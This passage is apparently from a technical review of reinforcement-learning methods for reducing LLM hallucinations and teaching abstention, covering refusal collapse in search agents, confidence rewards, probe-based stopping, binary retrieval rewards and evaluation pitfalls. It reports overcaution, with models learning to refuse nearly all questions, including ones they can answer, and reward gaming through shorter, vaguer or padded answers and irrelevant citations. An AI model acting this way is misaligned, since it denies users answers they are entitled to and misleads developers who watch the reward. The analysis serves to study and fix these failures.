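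Even a model that passed such a test would have learned to recognise an incomplete problem, which is different from recognising a gap in its own knowledge. For example, "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" is a complete question, but a model may not know the answer. Li and colleagues trained only on mathematics and code, and they list factual questions as future work.

### Search agents that refuse everything

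A search agent can look up information it lacks, but the search may fail. When it does, agents trained only to find right answers tend to make up an answer. *BAPO* (2026), an earlier attempt to fix this, reports that such agents almost never respond "I don't know".

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a Wikipedia search tool. The questions needed several linked facts, such as a person's birthplace and then the history of that place. Some runs started from the original model ("from scratch"). Others had a "cold start", in which the model first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

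Imitation alone taught the agent little about when to refuse. When 10%, 20% or 30% of the imitated examples were refusals, the agent refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of test questions, respectively. Adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning had unpredictable effects. With 30% unanswerable questions, the agent trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, while the cold-start agent refused fewer than 2%.

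The researchers also tried a fixed reward for refusing, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These are some of the results, averaged over three sets of 1,000 questions:

| Start | Reward for refusing | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| From scratch | Adaptive | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
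| Cold start | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Cold start | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Cold start | 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Cold start | Adaptive | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

A reward of only 0.05 for holding back an answer made the agent trained from scratch refuse almost every question, while the cold-start agent still answered most questions when the reward was 0.8.

### Does low early success explain the collapse?

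An untrained agent often searches badly or gets the output format wrong, so its first attempts may earn very little reward. With no penalty for wrong answers, a refusal worth 0.05 is better than an attempt under the decision rule only on questions where the agent succeeds less than 5% of the time. The rule alone could explain the collapse only if the agent's success rate were below 5% on nearly every question.

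That seems unlikely. Zhang and colleagues removed training questions that the model had failed in every trial, so it had answered each remaining question correctly at least once. The evidence is incomplete because they don't report the number of trials or the untrained agent's success rate, and a different version of the model may have run the trials.

The way the training signal was computed helps explain the collapse. For each question, the agent produced 16 rollouts. The training subtracted the group's average reward from each reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose eight rollouts refuse and eight give wrong answers. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.025, so each refusal scores +1 and each wrong answer −1. A refusal reward of 0.5 instead of 0.05 would have produced the same scores.

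If one of the eight answers is right, the standard deviation jumps to 0.24. The refusals' scores then add up to −1.3, a much weaker push towards answering than the push of +8 towards refusing in the group with no right answer. Groups with no right answer therefore count for too much. Averaging over all possible outcomes gives the success rate an agent needs for the two pushes to balance:

| Refusals in a group of 16 | Success rate needed |
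|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 8 | 18% |
| 12 | 25% |
| 15 | 50% |

Under the decision rule, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time should keep trying, but this training pushes it to refuse. As refusals spread, the required success rate rises towards 50%, leaving the agent further below it. Low early success can explain the collapse, but probably only together with the division by the standard deviation. This explanation also fits the cold-start result, because that agent already got 53% of test questions right before reinforcement learning. The calculation leaves out a separate reward for citing the right documents, which should have discouraged refusing without a search. Repeating the run without the division would test the explanation directly.

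An experiment with another method, TruthRL, fits the same account. TruthRL normally gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Models answered almost everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. The number of questions they answered dropped sharply at −0.9 and changed little as the reward rose further to 0. On a scale where a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one 1, −0.9 becomes 0.05, the value at which the search agent collapsed.

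### Refusing questions the model can answer

Removing the division by the standard deviation would not prevent every collapse. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a method without this division to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering every question would lose points on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused.

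They then tested 500 easy questions. Within ten training steps, the typical probability of answering one fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. The model had therefore learned a general habit of refusing from the penalties on the hard questions.

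Once a model has learned to withhold almost every answer, it is hard to train it to answer again. If a is the probability of answering, the training signal for that choice is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but about 0.001 at a = 0.001. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model pulls it back towards answering, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, answering collapsed by step 10 and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

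The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse because the model makes fewer mistakes that are penalized. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving. A fall in the share of easy questions that the model answers is a better warning sign.

Che and colleagues recommend not training the model to refuse at all. Instead, it always answers and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

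αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term gives the model the highest average reward when it reports its honest confidence. The αY term is necessary because the squared term alone can reward deliberate mistakes. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and reports 0.3, it earns 0.79 on average from the squared term. It would earn 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate mistake still earns 1.

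After training, the developer sets a threshold and withholds answers whose confidence is below it. In the experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence scores came from a linear probe, not the model's own words, so the result does not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably. The experiments also used short trivia questions and mixtures designed to cause a collapse.

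### An adaptive reward for refusing

Zhang and colleagues kept refusal as an action but adjusted its reward. They first estimate p, the agent's chance of answering each training question correctly, and set the starting reward for refusing to

1 − p^γ

They treat any p below 0.05 as 0.05. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1, and a lower value encourages more attempts. At γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.37 when p = 0.1 and 0.13 when p = 0.5. They describe p^γ as the expected reward for an attempt, but an attempt earns p on average. At γ = 0.2, refusing therefore earns more than attempting only when p is below about 0.25.

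These rewards are far above 0.05, yet the agent did not collapse even when trained from scratch, probably because a second adjustment lowers the reward for refusing when the agent refuses more often than the estimates predict. The reward approaches −1 when the agent refuses everything. For example, if every question has p = 0.1, the expected refusal rate is 37%. At an actual rate of 68%, the refusal reward would be about −0.31, lower than the reward for a wrong answer. The published results include no run without this adjustment, so they do not show how much the question-by-question estimates contribute.

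For the cold-start agent, the adaptive reward at γ = 0.2 led to about as many wrong answers as a fixed reward of 0.2 (27.9% against 27.3%) but more right ones (52.9% against 48.8%). The advantage was smaller at settings that produced more refusals, and each setting seems to have been run only once.

The averages also obscure that the cold-start agent did not refuse most often on the question set where it made the most errors. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets, it refused only 13.7% of questions and answered 46.8% wrongly, while on 2WikiMultiHopQA it refused 34.1% and answered 15.1% wrongly. Perhaps searches for MuSiQue questions more often return passages that look relevant but do not contain the answer.

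Developers can also change the search tool instead of the agent. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the tool returned an explanation when it found no adequate evidence. For two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, this reduced made-up answers to unanswerable questions by 84% without lowering accuracy on answerable ones. It helped little with Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead.

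### Stopping in the middle of reasoning

A model can also start an answer and abandon it once its reasoning goes wrong. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply the decision rule at every token. Their framework doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the threshold is r, the value of abstaining, and generation stops as soon as the estimated chance of a correct final answer falls below it.

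The estimate comes from a small neural-network probe on the model's last layer. To train it, the researchers had the model finish many solutions and labeled every token in each solution right or wrong, depending on whether the final answer was correct. The language model does not change, so this method cannot cause a collapse like those above. A developer can also move the threshold at any time.

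The tests covered two models, on school mathematics and on harder competition problems. On the competition problems, Phi-3-mini normally got 16% right. When the threshold was set to stop 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided before the model started writing. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. The threshold also stops many attempts that would have been right, so out of 100 problems, Phi-3-mini would give about 6 right answers instead of 16.

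Davidov and colleagues prove that, with a perfect estimate, the rule never earns less on average than always finishing. But it can stop too early. Suppose r is 0.2, and the next step has a 25% chance of revealing an approach with a 60% chance of success. Otherwise the attempt is hopeless, so the current chance of success is 15%. Stopping now earns 0.2. Taking one more step and then stopping if the attempt is hopeless earns 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.30, on average. The proof that the rule is optimal applies only when the model already chooses the best possible continuations.

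The probe transferred well between the two sets of mathematics problems, whereas Mrykhin and Malykh found poor transfer between trivia, mathematics and medicine. Davidov and colleagues did not test it on factual questions or on search agents, where a single search result can suddenly change the chance of success.

### What multi-turn training improves

RLAAR and the search agents learn from whole conversations or searches, and a better final result doesn't mean each step improved. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after such training at the same points in the same tasks. They sampled 16 next actions from each model and scored them, using exact calculations for a grid-navigation game and automatic tests for a programming task. After training, Qwen3-4B chose better actions at only 43% of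 the points in the game and 47% in the programming task.

The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, it chose better next actions in 66% and 67% of cases. From there, it finished the game 51% of the time, compared with 39% for the original model, and the programming task 38% of the time, compared with 23%. Its actions also compared better later in a task than at the beginning.

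An agent needs spare turns to recover, so the benefit shrinks when turns are limited. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts. The last column in each group gives the results for BudgetMix, a version of the training in which Zhu and colleagues vary the turn limit and state it in the prompt.

| Task | A quarter of the turns: original | Trained | BudgetMix | All turns: original | Trained | BudgetMix |
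|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary training did not improve on the original model in any of the four tasks. This result depends partly on the algorithm, since two other algorithms beat the original model on the grid game at that limit. BudgetMix did better at both limits, probably because a tight limit leaves little time to recover from a bad start.

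None of these tasks measures false statements, so they do not show that multi-turn training fails to make a chatbot's first answers more accurate. They are still a reason to measure errors at each turn, because a reward based only on the end of the conversation would not count a false answer that the model later corrects.

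## Checking a reported reduction against simpler methods

Single-turn reinforcement learning with an external fact check is simpler than using a probe or multi-turn training, and it may be enough for a developer who wants fewer false statements. The model writes one answer, a checker compares it with web documents, and the verdict becomes the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports 39.3% fewer hallucinations from this kind of training. This figure can't be compared directly with RLFR's 58% or the 77.6% for the house seller, because the three percentages count different things.

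### What the percentage counts

In long answers by Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a drop of 24.4 percentage points, or 39% in relative terms. The same abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on two sets of short questions, but these figures are percentage points, and reading them as relative reductions would greatly understate the improvement. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, a relative reduction of 62%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the relative reduction was 43%.

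The unit used to measure the reduction matters as much. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). False claims per biography therefore fell by 76%, from 21.2 to 5.0. For the same biographies, the reported error rate per claim fell by only 40% in relative terms, from 76.2% to 45.8%.

A third unit is the share of answers with no error at all, which rises when answers get shorter even if the model is no more accurate. Take an invented model whose answers contain eight claims, two of them false. Two training methods each halve the errors per answer:

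| | Claims per answer | False | True | Share false | Answers with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 10% |
| Method A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 32% |
| Method B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 14% | 34% |

The last column assumes that each claim's chance of being false is independent of the others. A developer could advertise either method as giving "50% fewer hallucinations", and both more than triple the share of answers with no false claims. But method A only makes the model write half as much, so the user loses three true claims along with the false one. Method B removes a false claim and keeps everything else. Developers should always report the number of true claims per answer, because it distinguishes the two methods. By this test, Chen and colleagues' result on biographies looks much more like method B.

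Counting claims does not show whether a model has become vaguer. A model that replaces "born on 3 July 1971" with "born in the twentieth century" makes as many claims as before and is wrong less often. It can also lower its error rate by adding true statements that nobody asked for. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, rewarded a model for citing papers that exist, and the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of references per answer rose slightly, so the model was not avoiding citations. But on one niche question it began to cite famous papers on other subjects, because the reward was for existence, not relevance.

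### Refusals on questions the model could answer

A model can reduce its errors on short questions by refusing to answer, so evaluators should also check the number of right answers. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that right answers fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. The model lost one right answer for about every 18 wrong ones it avoided on PopQA, and one for about every five on GPQA. When the researchers made it guess instead of refusing, it got as many right as before training, so training had not removed the knowledge needed for the answers it withheld.

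Scoring rules can hide refusals or very short answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained five published methods on one Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Of these, FAITH had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, at 37% compared with 35% for the original model. But its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the original model. On a second set of prompts, FAITH's share was 10% when answers without claims scored zero and 78% when they were excluded.

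### Graders, side effects and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues used different graders for training and testing. Qwen3-32B computed the rewards, while two OpenAI models extracted and checked the claims in the final test. This is better than RLFR's evaluation, where Gemini did both jobs, although different graders can still make the same mistakes.

The choice of grader can matter more than the training method. When Amatya and colleagues regraded answers to TruthfulQA with another model, up to a third of the labels changed. Checking biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. Two annotators labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many of the claims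 it counted as hallucinations were therefore true, and a model could lower its measured error rate by avoiding obscure but true claims.

A reduction is also less useful if the model gets worse at other things. Across ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and chat, Chen and colleagues' larger model averaged 61.6 before training and 62.2 after. The smaller one, with 4 billion parameters, went from 58.7 to 58.2. However, the researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of these tests, so they used the scores to help choose which model to evaluate. Tests not used in that choice would be better evidence.

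Training the same model twice can give different results, and testing one trained model on more questions does not measure that variation. RLFR's main figures average three runs. Chen and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread between runs, and Amatya and colleagues trained each method once. Goyal's result comes from a single run and the best of seven checkpoints. That checkpoint was chosen on the same 40 questions used for the final figure, so the result is probably somewhat overstated.

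The last check is whether the improvement carries over to new topics and longer conversations. Chen and colleagues tested only single requests, so their results do not show whether the model would keep a correct answer when a user objects, or whether it would build on its own earlier mistakes.

### Why an all-or-nothing reward can help

Chen and colleagues call their reward binary retrieval-augmented reward, or binary RAR. They took prompts from real conversations with chatbots, searched the web once for each prompt, and stored up to ten pages per search. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The checker compared each full answer with the most relevant stored passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

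If the reward were instead the share of claims that are true, a model could raise it by padding. When five of ten claims are false, adding ten trivially true ones raises the share from 50% to 75% without fixing an error. Under an all-or-nothing reward, extra claims can't raise the reward, and each one adds a risk of losing it.

There is also a mathematical reason. As with the sycophancy penalty, training on a reward R pushes the original model π₀ towards a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(R/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting away from π₀. When R is only 0 or 1 and β is small, this is very nearly

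π(y) = π₀(y) / P₀ if answer y passes the check, and 0 otherwise

where P₀ is the original model's chance of writing an answer that passes. All passing answers gain by the same factor, so the model keeps its original preferences among them. A graded reward also changes those preferences, and can push the model towards whatever style the grader likes.

The formula also explains how the model learns when to abstain. Binary RAR gives 1 for "I don't know" as well as for a right answer, so by the decision rule for abstention, the model would have no reason to risk an answer without the drift penalty. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves 75% right answers and 25% abstentions. On a harder question, where the original model was right 2% of the time and abstained 10%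 of the time, the result is 17% right answers and 83% abstentions. Real training stops before this limit, but Chen and colleagues found a change in the same direction. When they weakened the penalty too far in one test, the model wrote very short answers that passed the check but told the user little.

They compared binary RAR with a graded reward based on VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims and checks each one. For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers was 37.5% with binary RAR and 40.6% with the graded reward. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the general quality of chat answers. The original model scored 54.7, binary RAR 53.9 and the graded reward 42.2. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward did not solve the problem, so binary RAR's advantage seems to depend on checking the answer as a whole as well as on the two-valued score.

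All-or-nothing rewards work poorly for some prompts. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, a 10-claim answer passes 35% of the time and a 30-claim answer only 4% of the time, so training favours short answers. On RLFR's prompts, where the original Gemma made more than 17 false claims per answer, almost every answer would have earned 0, leaving almost no differences in reward to learn from. Binary RAR also penalises only claims that the stored pages contradict, so an answer can earn full reward even if it includes an invented detail that those pages don't mention.

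### When answers get shorter

A framework from December 2025 shows what can happen without the drift penalty. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave long answers 1 if a judging model found every claim supported and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for giving too little information and another 0.2 for garbled text. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, with the last column calculated from the other two:

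| Test | Claims per answer | Share true | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| General long answers | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Accuracy improved on all three tests, but the model's answers contained fewer true claims on two of them. A second model, MiMo-7B, produced fewer true claims on all three. The penalty for brevity was probably too small to prevent this. A brief answer that is certain to pass scores 0.8, so a full answer has a higher expected score only if its chance of containing no errors is above 80%.

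The share of biographies without an error rose from 5% to 44%, but this share includes refusals, because an answer with no claims counts as correct. The model refused about 30% of these questions. On SimpleQA's short questions, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%, so all of the improvement came from refusing. On TriviaQA, however, right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Refusals also depended on the prompt's wording. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to admit when it did not know. When the test prompts left this instruction out, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

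Some of the same researchers later measured what the shorter answers leave out, using a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *From Refuse to Richness*). Training Qwen3-4B with an all-or-nothing reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the checklist fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The model's win rate in creative writing, which it was not trained on, fell from 21% to 11%. A mixed reward gave half its weight to full support, 40% to coverage and 10% to beating the original model's answer. It raised the share of fully supported answers only to 27%, but it also raised coverage to 0.50 and the creative writing win rate to 29%.

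These results conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that all-or-nothing training preserves general ability. The models, prompts and tests all differ, so it is hard to say why. When the 2025 framework rewarded the share of supported claims instead, it did slightly better per claim. The argument for all-or-nothing reward therefore depends more on preserving answer quality than on removing more errors.

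### Rewarding individual statements

A reward for the whole answer does not show the model which statement was wrong. RLFH, the method that Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) describe in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, grades each statement separately. (The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2025.) The model being trained splits its own answer into statements, compares each with Wikipedia passages, and labels it on a five-step scale from correct to wrong. It also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5. The reward for truth is

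r = α · f(truth label) · |g(informativeness)|

where f is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, so a false central claim costs more than a false aside. Training attaches this reward to the statement's last token. A second reward, for informative sentences, discourages the model from saying nothing.

Averaged over three sets of prompts, the share of true statements rose modestly, from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. On biographies, Qwen answered 59% of the prompts, down from 73%. Its correct facts per answer fell from 20.9 to 17.5, while its false ones fell further, from 23.1 to 15.5.

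When Wen and colleagues combined all the feedback into one reward per answer, the averages were only 64.7% for Llama and 65.1% for Qwen. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues' findings, because the combined reward still gave partial credit. A larger model did the final grading, so the measured gain does not depend on the trained model grading itself, which may lead it to approve its own mistakes.

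### What happened when others repeated the training

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with binary RAR as a baseline for their own method. Their F1 score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number that are. Averaged over five benchmarks, it rose from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed for Qwen3-8B (65.6 to 65.8), and fell slightly for Qwen3-4B (60.6 to 59.7).

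The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with the original, even though F1 is not an error rate. F1 should rise sharply if the number of correct claims stays the same and most of the false ones disappear, but on biographies Qwen3-8B's F1 only went from 39.9 to 40.1. Different training data or settings could explain this, and the researchers had less reason to tune a rival's method than their own.

Amatya and colleagues tested five methods, and none fully reproduced its published results. On a shared set of tests, they found no substantial improvement over the model before training. They trained on a smaller scale than the original work, in one case for a tenth as long, so they may have missed real gains, but the published gains still look fragile. They did not test binary RAR or RLFH.

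### The main methods side by side

The percentages reported for these methods aren't comparable, because their units, starting points and graders differ. Removing a third of the errors is easier when a model is wrong three quarters of the time than when it is rarely wrong. Some figures also reflect more than the trained model, such as RLFR's 58% figure, which depends on probes that keep running while the model writes.

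A fair test would train the same model on the same prompts separately with a probe's score, an external fact check and a multi-turn reward, then have an independent grader score all the answers. None of the studies here ran such a test. It should also compare costs. RLFR's estimated 90-fold saving is relative to having Gemini search the web for every reply, whereas binary RAR searches once per prompt and uses an open model as its checker. A probe may still be cheaper than binary RAR, but probably by much less than 90-fold.

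| Method | Model | Signal | What was measured | Reported change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (*Inference-Time Intervention*) | Alpaca | Direction in activations, no training | Share of true answers × share of informative ones | 32.5% → 65.1% | Old, small model |
| Stopping at a probe's warning (Obeso and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | Probe score, no training | Right and wrong short answers | Fewer wrong answers | Loses about half of the right answers |
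| RLFR (*Features as Rewards*) | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Probes on a frozen copy | False claims per long answer | 58% fewer | Same grader for training labels and results |
| Critic's penalty (Jia and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Attention-based risk score and word overlap | Answers with unsupported content | 32.0% → 21.2%, compared with another system | Unclear whether the critic caused the fall |
| Belief reward (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Llama 8B | Judge's estimate of the listener's beliefs | Belief misalignment | 77.6% lower | One task and an unreliable judge |
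| RLAAR | Qwen3-8B | Answer check and the word "Abstain" | Abstention when details are missing | 33.5% → 73.4% | Model may learn to count turns |
| Adaptive refusal reward (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B with search | Answer key and reward for refusing | Wrong answers | 43.6% → 27.9% | Apparently one run per setting |
| Binary RAR (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Whole answer free of contradictions | False share of claims in long answers | 61.9% → 37.5% | Little change in a rerun on Qwen |
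| 2025 framework (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Every claim supported, with penalties | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 70.6% → 13.0% | Refusals and shorter answers |
| RLFH (Wen and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Model's own grading of each statement | Share of true statements | 63.9% → 68.6% | Small gain, and the model grades itself in training |
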